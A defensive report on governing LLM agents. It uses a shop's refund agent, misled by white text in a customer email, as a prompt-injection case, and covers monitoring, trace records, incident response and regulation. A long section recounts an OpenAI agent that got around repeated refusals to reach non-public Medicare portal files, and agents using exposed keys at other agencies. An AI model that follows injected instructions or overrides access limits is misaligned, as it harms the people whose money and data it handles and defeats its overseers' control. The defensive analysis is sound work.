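The shop could isolate customers' emails by having one agent read them and pass a few fixed fields to another. But if the second agent trusts those fields more than it would trust the email, an attacker who misleads the first agent gains influence over the second.

When one agent delegates a task to another, Claude Code's auto mode checks the task as it is handed over and the work when it comes back. The first check is necessary because the second agent receives its task as though a user had written it, so an action that nobody requested can look authorised. In the second check, the classifier reviews everything the second agent did, in case something it read misled it. If the classifier finds a problem, it passes the result on with a warning, so the main agent may still act on bad information. Anthropic hasn't published separate error rates for these two checks.

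*Beyond Single-Model Injection* measures a defence against hostile messages between agents. Each message carried a cryptographic signature and a record of which agents had contributed to it, and receiving agents set aside unsigned messages. The attacks' success rate fell from 31% to 2.8%. The test used models from 2024 and a fixed set of attacks, so newer models and persistent attackers could give quite different results.

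The reason for the improvement is also unclear, since an agent misled by a hostile email can still sign its own message. The record of contributors might help the receiving agent distrust that message, but the paper doesn't test the record separately from the signatures.

The paper reports that 4.2% of attacks still succeeded with all four of its defences running. However, averaging its results for the four types of attack, weighted by the number of attacks in each, gives 3.2%. The same calculation reproduces its 31.2% figure for the undefended system, so the 4.2% is probably a mistake. The difference is small, but a company should repeat the test on its own agents before relying on either number.

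## Can an operator detect, reconstruct and respond to a failure?

When an attack gets past both the guardrails and the limits on an agent's environment, the damage depends partly on how quickly someone notices. The number of blocked requests is the easiest figure to watch, but it mostly counts failed attacks, along with some harmless requests.

An operator can't tell from the number of blocked requests whether an attack succeeded. Suppose the shop's guardrails block 40 requests on an ordinary day and 40 on the day of the lamp email. The log of the clerk's request contains only successful, authorised calls: the agent read the email, looked up the order, issued a $450 refund within the clerk's limit and sent a polite reply. A day with no blocks could mean that nobody attacked the shop or that every attack worked, and a sudden rise could come from a badly worded rule that blocks ordinary customers.

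A better monitor compares what the agent did with a fact that the attacker can't change. The shop could run an hourly query that lists every refund larger than the amount due in the order record. The query would list the $450 refund against the $38 due, whichever gate had failed and however the attacker had worded the email. It would also list genuine goodwill payments, so someone would have to check the list against managers' approvals. The query covers only refunds, so the shop would need a different one to detect whether an email had caused the agent to send one customer another customer's address.

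### Monitoring the whole application

In a February 2026 position paper, Zhang and colleagues make the general case for this kind of monitoring. No large program is free of defects, and an LLM's behaviour varies too much for engineers to formally prove it correct, as they can with some ordinary software. Operators should therefore treat attacks and failures as normal operating conditions and prepare to respond to them. Companies already do this for their computers through endpoint detection and response, in which a team watches running systems and follows set procedures when something goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that LLM applications lack an equivalent, and that this holds back trustworthy deployment more than any shortage of model capability. A misled model may produce only fluent text and valid tool calls, without a recognisable symptom such as the crash or error code that ordinary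 software tends to produce when it fails.

Their scheme starts from eight stages of a request:

1. The user sends a prompt.
2. The application finds out which tools are available.
3. It sends the model a combined prompt, and the model may draw on documents, databases or memory.
4. The model returns an intermediate answer and a plan for tool calls.
5. The application runs the tools and collects the results.
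6. It assembles the final prompt.
7. The model writes the final response.
8. The application delivers the response to the user.

For each threat, the scheme identifies the ways in and the evidence to log. The paper lists fourteen categories of threat:

| Threat | One way it can happen |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A retrieved document contains instructions |
| Adversarial inputs | Invisible characters break up a word that a filter looks for |
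| Response manipulation | A series of innocent-looking messages gradually changes the model's behaviour |
| Denial of service or unbounded loops | One request makes the agent call expensive tools again and again |
| Live data poisoning | Fake ratings teach the application to prefer a fraudulent supplier |
| Live model poisoning | Someone replaces the model file in the company's own store |
| Sensitive data leakage | A search returns documents that the user has no right to read |
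| Cross-context disclosure | A faulty cache gives one user an answer meant for another |
| Memorisation leakage | The model's confidence scores help an attacker recover memorised data |
| Deployment model theft | An attacker trains a copy on the model's answers |
| Watermark removal and fingerprint evasion | Paraphrasing removes marks that identify the text's origin |
| Model drift | Users' requests change over time |
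| Misinformation | The application automatically publishes answers from an unreliable source |
| Application misuse | A user keeps rewording a refused request |

A check on a single message would miss many of the proposed signals. To detect response manipulation, the application scores the safety of each turn and tracks whether the scores fall over the conversation. To detect runaway loops, it counts the steps, tokens and tool calls that each request causes. It also logs every change to a stored memory entry and tags each response with the entries the model used. If the shop's agent had saved the lamp email's claim about management approval, those tags would let the shop find every later refund that relied on it.

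Zhang and colleagues propose this scheme and illustrate it with invented attacks. They give no detection or false-alarm rates for the signals described here, and false alarms could add up quickly because the scheme calls for dozens of signals. If the shop used 30, and each wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate requests independently of the others, together they would flag about 3% of the shop's 99,000 legitimate requests. That is some 2,900 requests, about as many as its original guardrail wrongly blocked. A monitor's false alarm takes up a reviewer's time rather than denying a customer a refund, but reviewers who read thousands of harmless cases will probably start to skim them.

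### What the record has to contain

If the shop's query flags the refund and someone investigates a week later, seven fields would be enough to reconstruct most of what happened. They overlap with the record that travels with a request from gate to gate, but the shop has to keep them after the request ends.

| Field | Entry for order 4417 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The clerk's identity, the time and her exact words | Did she ask for $450? |
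| Sources read | The email's text and sender; the order record showing $38 | Where did the figure come from? |
| Versions | The model, standing instructions and refund policy in use | Had anything changed since the last test, and which other requests ran on the same versions? |
| Gate decisions | Input check passed; email filter not run; refund rule allowed; output check passed | Which check missed the attack, and which never ran? |
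| Tool arguments | Refund, order 4417, $450 | What did the agent ask the payment service to do? |
| Approvals | None required | Did anyone see the amount before it went out? |
| Outcome | Payment reference, amount paid and reply sent | Did the money leave, and can the shop recover it? |

The first two rows show that the clerk wasn't at fault, because she never mentioned $450 and the figure appears only in the email. The gate decisions show that the operator needs to fix the email filter, which didn't run, and a refund rule that never compares the payment with the order. Without the sources, the same log would make it look as if a clerk had been too generous.

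The shop needs to save the email as the model received it. A screenshot from the clerk's computer would not show the white text. If the source had been a web page, its owner could have changed it since. The shop should also save the model's outputs, because running the same request again may give a different result.

In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) argue that a trace should also include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, because without it an auditor can't recover the reason for an action. That could help when several sources contain the same figure. But written reasoning may leave out what actually influenced the model, so the shop should treat it as a lead and rely on the sources for evidence.

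### Privacy and the log

A complete record contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and the tool arguments may contain passwords or access keys. An attacker who gains access to the log could find more personal data there than the agent could retrieve for any one request. If the shop uses an LLM to search its logs, the hostile email will also reach that model.

Hashing reduces what the shop has to store. A hash lets an investigator confirm that a copy of an email matches the one the agent read, but it doesn't reveal the email's contents. Because any edit changes the hash, investigators can't use it to find variants of the same attack. Hashes of short values offer little privacy. Anyone with the log could hash all 10,000 four-digit order numbers in well under a second and see which one matches. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this for as long as the key stays secret.

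Redaction, which removes names, addresses and account numbers before storage, leaves more for an investigator to read. The white text about management approval would remain, since it contains no personal details. But automatic redaction misses some personal data, and it may remove evidence, such as the bank account number in an injected instruction to make a payment.

Retention limits control how long the remaining risk lasts. The shop might keep the full text of emails for 90 days, with access limited to a few people, and keep amounts, versions and gate decisions for longer. It would also need to suspend deletion for any request under investigation. The right period varies by operator because it has to exceed the time the operator usually takes to discover a problem. An operator with poor monitoring won't know how long that is.

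### Finding a check that never ran

A record of a guardrail's verdicts, like the one Uber keeps, covers only the requests that reached the guardrail. To find requests that bypassed it, the operator needs a trace, which links all the work done for one request. Each piece of work, such as a retrieval, a model call or a tool call, is recorded as a "span" with a start time, an end time and a link to the span that caused it. OpenTelemetry is an open standard that gives different products a common format for this data.

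With traces, the shop can list the checks that every refund must pass and search for refunds whose trace lacks one of them. This would expose the Microsoft-style misconfiguration described earlier, in which an agent's settings leave tool responses unscanned. But the search can flag refunds that were checked, because a guardrail may run without being set up to record a span. It can also miss failures, because a span doesn't prove that the guardrail received the dangerous text. In the attribution study, WildGuard ran on every image attack but received only a harmless caption.

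Traccia is a commercial platform built on OpenTelemetry. Naik and colleagues, who work at its maker, Algen.AI, argue that existing tools each cover only part of the problem. Platforms that evaluate LLM outputs can detect injections and leaked personal data, but they lack the hardware-based cryptographic checks needed to detect tampering with the AI system itself. Experiment trackers can confirm which model a company released but don't track what it does after release. General monitoring products record a jump in computing use but can't distinguish a normal data fetch from a jailbreak. Traccia combines traces with what the paper calls passive guardrail assessment, and stores the results in a ledger with a hash of each record's content.

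The hashes can reveal that someone altered a record later, unless that person could also replace the stored hash. They can't show that the record was complete when the software wrote it. As a partial check, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the events the application sent with those the monitoring system received. Naik and colleagues also claim that Traccia produces compliance evidence "without invading any data privacy". Hashes alone can't achieve that, because investigators will sometimes need the original text, which someone has to store.

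The paper offers an architectural analysis and has no evaluation section, so it isn't good evidence that the platform reliably finds missing guardrails. A buyer could test this with little effort by switching off one guardrail in a copy of the application, sending the copy a few hundred requests and checking whether the platform reports the guardrail missing. Repeating the test with the guardrail running but its reporting switched off would show whether the platform can distinguish a missing guardrail from one that isn't reporting.

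### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

Once the shop knows that something is wrong, it should first stop the agent from doing more harm. Revoking the agent's refund credential is usually the best start, because the agent can still answer questions about deliveries. If the agent uses credentials that expire after ten minutes, the shop also has to stop the service that issues them, or the agent will obtain another.

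Stopping the agent's session is a separate step from revoking its refund credential, because a session without that credential can still send emails. A refund that is already queued may go out even after the session ends, unless the payment service rechecks the credential. The shop also has to quarantine the lamp email and remove any memory entries that came from it. Otherwise, the next clerk who asks about order 4417 will start the attack again.

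Blocking network traffic matters most when the agent may be sending data to an outsider. The shop could stop refunds this way only by blocking its own payment service, which would stop every customer's payment. If the company isolates the agent in a way that hides its activity from security software, as some companies did with Claude Cowork, the team may not know which connections to block and may have to cut them all. The team should copy the logs before shutting anything down, since deleting a container can delete the evidence.

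The shop can undo only some actions. It can restore a changed address from the previous version of the record, and it may be able to cancel a refund that the bank hasn't processed. Once the bank has processed the refund, the shop has to ask the customer to return the money. It can't recall an email that contained someone else's data. The investigators should also search for other victims and payments, because an attacker who succeeded once has probably tried again. They can use the query for refunds above the amount due and a text search for phrases from the attacker's email.

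The shop then has to tell everyone affected, which could include customers whose data leaked, the payment company and the model's supplier. It could practise its response by planting a harmless instruction in a test email and timing how long staff take to notice it, revoke the credential and identify the source. These times correspond to the system-level metrics that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang asked researchers to report.

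### The Medicare portal

A case from 2026 shows how long it can take to detect, reconstruct and respond to a failure. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

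Customers could not use the agent. OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the access happened "during internal training and evaluation". According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays more of that statement, the model was experimental, OpenAI never intended to release it, and it ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI's account mentions no attacker or injected instruction. The agent had trouble finding the answer and went beyond what it was allowed to do. This failure doesn't fit neatly into any of Zhang and colleagues' fourteen categories.

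Before it reached the portal, the agent had failed to get non-public data from another agency. The portal also refused it at first. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that blocks were "clearly coming back" and that the agent found a way around them. The useful signal for an operator would have been a run of refusals followed by a success from the same source, because a count of blocked requests would have made the portal's defences look effective.

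Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline using emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The dates are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
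| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

Neither side appears to have detected the access when it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected it. OpenAI found it only in a retrospective review, begun after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI must have kept records of the June run, since the review found the access in them. It is much less clear how the agent was monitored at the time, but any monitoring didn't lead anyone to act for almost eight weeks. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes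 to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the company has since added network restrictions and monitoring.

The 29 days between OpenAI's internal note and its email are harder to excuse than the 54 days before the note, because the company already knew about the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had learned that it was better to notify people with partial information, and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public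 glare* (2026).

The way OpenAI sent the notice caused a further delay. The company emailed an address for tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability", and the message sat in the inbox for almost 36 hours until the daily check. An operator whose agent has entered someone else's system should find a named security contact, telephone if possible, and begin by saying that the access has already happened.

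The first account was also wrong about whether the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence of this, but its statement later that month said the model had retrieved some. Services Australia therefore had less reason to change its passwords and keys in the weeks between. The error doesn't justify waiting for a complete account, because a first notice can list what the sender hasn't yet checked and advise the recipient to change credentials as a precaution.

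Such activity can look ordinary when the requests carry working credentials, as they did at two other agencies in OpenAI's review. The crime statistics bureau in New South Wales has a public mapping tool that supplies credentials for its own data requests, and OpenAI's model used the tool to retrieve configuration details and job logs. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system. Australia's deputy prime minister initially described the activity at these agencies as "entirely normal".

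By October, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, with its own models doing much of the reading. The review went back to November 2025, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. The search is possible only because OpenAI kept the data. A 30-day retention limit would have erased the record of the June access before anyone looked for it. Most of this material presumably comes from OpenAI's own tests, but a business that kept everything for a year would be storing its customers' correspondence.

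Even a search on this scale may miss some agent activity. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce used data on the open web to find new details about OpenAI's agents, including a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website. Transluce also found suspicious agent activity on other government sites but couldn't clearly attribute it to OpenAI. A website's owner usually has only the network address and content of each request, so tracing an agent to its operator may depend on the operator having recorded every site its agents contacted.

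## Which parts of the governance stack still lack a tested control or an owner?

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had trained the model, run the agent and kept the logs, so there was little doubt about who had to respond. Most companies split those jobs with suppliers. The shop buys its model from one supplier and its email filter from another, but it wrote the refund rule and connected the parts itself. If the agent refunds $450 when the shop owes $38, each supplier may be able to show that its product worked as designed.

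Several published texts address who is responsible for what. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. OWASP publishes lists of risks. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), it has also received a donated Agent Control Standard, which extends its advice to enforcing rules while an agent runs. Illinois has passed a law on developers of the largest models, and the EU's AI Act covers some companies that use AI as well as those that build it.

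### Coverage of the eight components

In the table, an independent test means that people who didn't build the control measured how well it works. "None found" means we found no example in published research, standards or company accounts, though one may exist.

| Component | Published design | Independent test | Production use | Standard or guidance | Party normally responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
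| Policy | Uber's lists for each agent; one policy compiled for every gate | None found | Uber | ISO/IEC 42001; joint guidance | Deploying company |
| Identity | A separate identity and temporary credentials for each agent | None found | No operator's account found, though AWS supplies the parts | OAuth 2.0 for tool connections; joint guidance | Deploying company |
| Permissions | Rules on tool calls; sandboxes and virtual machines | Outside researchers have reported flaws; no measured failure rate found | Anthropic, Google | Joint guidance; Agent Control Standard | Deploying company, using a platform's controls |
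| Guardrails | Many | Several, mostly of single guardrails | Uber, Anthropic, Meta | Joint guidance; no limit on error rates found | Vendor for the product; deploying company for where it runs |
| Monitoring | Zhang and colleagues' scheme; Traccia | None found for a complete system | Uber, for its guardrail's verdicts | OpenTelemetry for the data format; joint guidance | Deploying company |
| Incident response | General steps only | None found | OpenAI, after the Medicare access | Joint guidance | Deploying company, with its suppliers |
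| Change control | Uber's release steps | None found | Uber | ISO/IEC 42001; joint guidance | Whoever makes the change |
| Audit | Ge's log that nobody can rewrite; Illinois's annual audits | None found | None found for deployed agents | ISO/IEC 42001; Illinois law, for large developers only | None found for most deploying companies |

No cell reads "none exists", because nobody can inspect every company's systems, but it is possible to show that a single product lacks a control. Ge read the source code of the agent framework OpenClaw and found no fixed check on tool calls, only a text file of behavioural rules that the software added to the prompt. OpenClaw kept logs, but in a directory where a compromised agent could change or delete them.

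Guardrails are the only component with several independent measurements, as one would expect in a field that tests them one at a time. The evidence for change control comes mainly from one company's description of its own process. The evidence for incident response is even weaker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list incident response as an open problem for LLM systems, along with containing tool calls and making defences work together.

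The eight components may also leave out what Darapaneni and colleagues call "budget and breaker", one of their seven governance functions. The shop could add this by capping the total that its agent can refund in a day and stopping the agent automatically when it reaches the cap. That wouldn't prevent the first $450 refund, but it would limit the loss if the same attacker sent 50 more emails before anyone noticed.

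### How many companies have these controls?

The same few technology companies appear repeatedly in the production column. They employ specialists and chose to publish, so their controls are probably better than average. A search found no 2026 survey with a published method that counts how many organisations have each component.

The available figures mostly measure interest. The OWASP GenAI Security Project reports more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 list of LLM risks within 48 hours, and more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. Downloads don't show how many of the listed risks a company has addressed, if any.

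A useful survey would also need precise questions. The shop could truthfully answer yes to "Do you use guardrails?" even if no filter ran on customers' emails. Because a clerk types each request, it could also say that a person oversees the agent. More revealing questions would be which of the agent's tools can move money, what share of their calls pass through a tested check, and who can switch the agent off on a Sunday.

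### Binding duties and advice

| Text | Force | Who it applies to | What it asks of the assembled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Binding from January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Developers of the largest models | Nothing specific to a customer's application |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers | Logs, human oversight, accuracy and security |
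| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Assigned roles, risk assessment, internal audits |
| Joint guidance | Advice | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Layered controls, a risk owner, approval of high-impact actions |
| OWASP's lists | Advice | Anyone building or securing AI applications | Attention to a shared list of risks |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law, signed on July 6, 2026, as the first in any state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure and whistleblower duties start in 2027, and the duty to publish a safety framework and have it audited starts a year later.

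Very little of this affects the shop. The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which may differ in detail from the signed law, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million need an audit. In the bill, "deploy" means making a model available to others, so building a support agent on someone else's model doesn't count.

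A "catastrophic risk" must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The shop's agent would have to make about 2.4 million overpayments of $412 each in one incident to reach $1 billion.

The bill requires a frontier developer to tell the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia what it knew. But on the published facts, the Medicare access probably wouldn't have qualified as a critical safety incident. Most of the bill's definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and the rest covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

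Developers must publish the intended uses of each new or "substantially modified" frontier model and any general restrictions on its use, which could help companies that buy models. Large developers must also explain how they decide whether a change is substantial. But a developer that retuned a classifier without changing the model might decide that the change didn't count, and buyers would still have to discover it through their own regular tests.

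Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system in its work (a "deployer") must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. A company that builds a system on a bought model and puts it into service under its own name is probably a provider too. It would then have to meet the requirements on accuracy, security and record-keeping for the system as a whole.

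The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has moved them to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A lamp shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an insurer's assistant would be if it set prices for people's life or health insurance. The shop therefore has no specific duty under either law to test its agent's refunds, though ordinary consumer and data-protection law still applies.

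The joint guidance comes much closer to the shop's situation, but it's only advice. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, co-wrote the guidance and announced it on May 1. The agencies recommend that companies use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would rule out an agent that handles customers' records and sends them money. They also recommend that a person approve actions that do a lot of damage or are hard to reverse, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

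Some of the advice goes further than the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. Yang's tests suggest that this adds less protection than it seems to, because LLM judges often miss the same dangerous actions.

OWASP's lists are most useful for naming a problem. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces ten risks and gives a real incident for six of them. The four without one are abuse of identity and privileges, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, and people trusting an agent too much. The lamp email fits "tool misuse", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as misuse of legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. The shop had all three: a clerk's vague request,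 a $500 limit on a $38 debt, and the white text.

"Excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than its job needs, ranks third on OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks. For this edition, the project compared its experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents, so the ranking has better support than opinion alone. The announcement of the Agent Control Standard includes no test results or figures on how many companies use it.

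### Who could have prevented the refund?

Suppose the shop's log again shows that the input check passed, the email filter never ran, the refund rule allowed the payment and nobody had to approve it. Several parties could have acted differently.

| Party | What it could have done | Why that might not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trained the model to resist instructions in emails | Training makes compliance less likely but can't rule it out |
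| Guardrail vendor | Built a filter that detects white text | The filter never ran |
| Shop's engineers | Run the filter on every email and compared each refund with the order | Filters miss some attacks, and finance would have to agree to the comparison |
| Shop's finance manager | Limited the agent to the amount due, with a manager's approval for more | A false complaint could still change the amount due |
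| Clerk | Named the amount in her request | She couldn't see the white text and had no reason to expect it |
| Payment service | Delayed an unusual refund | The payment was authorised and not unusually large |

The finance manager had the easiest and most reliable remedy, a limit tied to the order record. The engineers come next because they could have proposed the limit and were responsible for running the filter. The model provider and the guardrail vendor could have made the attack less likely to succeed, but without the order record, neither could tell that $450 was wrong.

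The shop's $500 limit was reasonable for clerks, who look at the order before they decide on an amount. The agent was given the same limit but lacked the clerks' judgement. The finance manager may not have realised that the agent could take a figure from a customer's email, and the engineers may have assumed that finance was happy for it to spend up to $500, which would explain why neither noticed the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that governance mechanisms designed for people don't always work for agents, as with this limit.

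The agencies describe a similar case, in which a support agent uses another company's scheduling component and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the component and then reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on each request would have helped there, but not in the shop, where the clerk did have permission to refund $450.

Most rows of the coverage table list the "deploying company" as the responsible party, which leaves it mostly unclear who inside the company is responsible. The finance manager and the engineers each understood half of the problem, but someone had to be responsible for how the refund rule worked once an agent was using it.

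### Who sets the error rates?

The joint guidance doesn't set acceptable error rates. A single number wouldn't suit every company, because the right rate depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

Of the shop's 100,000 requests, 1,000 are attacks. Suppose the vendor's guardrail has a strict setting that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 3% of legitimate requests, and a lenient one that catches 90% and wrongly blocks 1%. The lenient setting misses 50 more attacks, which cost the shop another $20,600 if each one succeeds and costs $412. But it also wrongly blocks 1,980 fewer requests. The strict setting is therefore worth using only if each wrongly blocked request costs the shop less than about $10.40.

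If a clerk can clear a blocked request in two minutes, the strict setting is probably cheaper. If one in 20 blocked customers takes $300 of business elsewhere, each block costs $15 on average, and the lenient setting is better. The guardrail vendor doesn't know these figures, and the shop's engineers probably don't either. The person who runs customer service should set the target rates with finance, and the engineers should report whether the guardrail meets them.

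This calculation works for small, independent losses. It would be a poor way to decide how often the agent may send one customer's address to another customer, because the person whose address is shared bears the harm and hasn't agreed to it.

### Who accepts the remaining risk?

Even with good controls, some attacks will succeed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors. They don't recommend a particular job title for these roles, which is reasonable because companies differ so much in size.

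The risk owner should at least have a budget that covers the loss and the authority to switch off the agent. An engineer who can see the danger but can't stop the agent is a poor choice, and so is a director who signs a form without knowing what the agent can do. The shop's risk owner might accept up to $2,000 a month in mistaken refunds from the current model, and review that decision after any change to the model, its tools or the refund rule. Without a limit and a review date, the approval would still apply even if the agent had become much more powerful.

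A company can accept financial risk to itself, but it must reduce privacy risks to its customers as far as the law requires, even if its risk owner would accept more risk.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents work together. In one of the agencies' examples, separate planning, retrieval and execution agents all contribute to a mistaken payment. Because each agent has a narrow role and the logs are fragmented, investigators can't tell which one caused the error. Naming an owner for the whole task would avoid some of the dispute, because that person would be responsible whichever agent was at fault.

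### Who approves new tools?

The agencies advise companies to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and to check regularly that those versions are still secure. That leaves open who approves the tools. Security staff can examine a tool's code and its supplier, but they may not know how the business will use it.

Suppose the shop adds a tool that issues store credit. Security approves it because the code is safe and the supplier is reputable. But the refund rule doesn't mention store credit, and the next lamp email asks for $450 in credit instead of a refund. Reviewing the tool alone wouldn't reveal this problem. Someone has to check what the agent could do with the new tool and all its existing ones, and whether the permission rules, the guardrail's list and the monitoring queries cover it.

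Any tool that moves money, sends messages outside the company or reaches personal data should need the risk owner's approval after security has examined it. Low-risk tools, such as one that looks up delivery times, could need only security's approval. If every tool needed a director's signature, staff would probably find ways around the process.

### How duties divide between suppliers and the deploying company

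The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide their advice by audience. The design section is mainly for agent developers, the development section is for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation sections are for vendors and operators. This division makes sense when one company sells a finished agent to another. A company that builds its own agent is both developer and operator, so nearly all of the advice applies to it.

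The shop couldn't follow some of the agencies' advice. For instance, they recommend exposing the model to adversarial examples during training, which the shop usually can't do with a closed model. Their scheme also has no separate role for the model provider or for a company that sells only a guardrail, so the contracts between these companies have to define those roles.

Each duty should go to whoever has the information to carry it out. The model provider knows when it is about to change the model or its safeguards, so it should warn customers beforehand. It should also publish what it knows about the model's resistance to injection. The guardrail vendor knows how its product behaves, so it should supply error rates at a fixed threshold, specify what text the guardrail needs, and explain what the guardrail returns when it times out. The deploying company should handle anything that depends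 on how the parts fit together, because no supplier can see the whole system.

A contract that makes the vendor pay for missed attacks could give the vendor a reason to improve its product, but also a reason to block more legitimate requests, since those blocks hurt the shop. The two companies would also argue over whether the guardrail ever received the email. The shop would need the logs of its gates' decisions to make a claim.

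### Should standards require tests of whole systems?

There is a good case for keeping standards general. Anthropic's and Uber's guardrails do such different jobs that a single limit on false blocks is unlikely to suit both. A required benchmark could be just as unhelpful. Akinrele and Gowda found that the best detector depended on the data, and companies would soon tune their guardrails to the required test.

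The agencies have little confidence in current tests. They write that evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real deployments. They say these weaknesses can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. A standard that relied on such tests today could give companies false confidence.

ISO/IEC 42001 avoids this problem by regulating how an organisation manages its AI. A company has to assign responsibilities, assess and treat its risks, audit itself and have management review the results. Certification shows that the company has a process for deciding which risks to accept, but not that a particular agent will refuse a hostile instruction.

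The opposite view is that an audit that doesn't test the whole system checks only paperwork. Suppose an auditor visits the shop before the lamp email arrives. The shop has a written refund limit, a contract for an email filter, a log and a named manager, so it could easily pass. The auditor would have to send an email through the system to discover that the filter doesn't run. Documents can also describe each part accurately but omit how the parts interact. For example, Alotaibi and colleagues saw extra refusals when they combined their defences.

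The law firm Cooley (2026) argues that the Illinois audits move regulation from documenting how companies manage AI risk to demonstrating that their processes work as intended. The bill's text only partly supports this. The auditor must be independent, can examine unredacted documents, and must assess the developer's internal controls and compliance with the law. But the bill doesn't require the auditor to attack the system or measure how often its safeguards fail. The auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its framework, so a developer that promised weak tests might get much the same audit report as one that promised demanding tests.

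The two views can be reconciled, because a standard can require every company to test its assembled system without setting the pass mark or supplying the attacks. The shop would write down its own limit, for example that no refund above the amount due goes out without a manager's approval. The tester would plant hostile emails in a copy of the system connected to a simulated payment service and count the payments that break the limit. The tester would also send ordinary complaints and count how many the system wrongly blocks.

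If 300 different attacks produced no forbidden payments, the shop could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1% for attacks of that kind. The result wouldn't cover a cleverer attacker, so the tester should be free to adapt the emails after seeing what fails. Such testing would cost far more than reading documents, and a small shop might reasonably decide to stop letting the agent pay refunds instead.

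Analysis on paper can still reveal serious problems if it covers the whole system. The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that starts from the losses a company wants to avoid and works back through the actions that could cause them. For the shop, the loss is money and the action is a refund above the amount due. The analyst would ask what could lead the agent to request one, and what would stop it. The refund rule doesn't check the order, so this analysis could expose the gap before anyone wrote a test email, but it wouldn't reveal that the filter was switched off.

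An auditor's annual test would go out of date the next time the system changed. The auditor should therefore check that the company has repeated its own tests after each change, and rerun a few of them on the current system.
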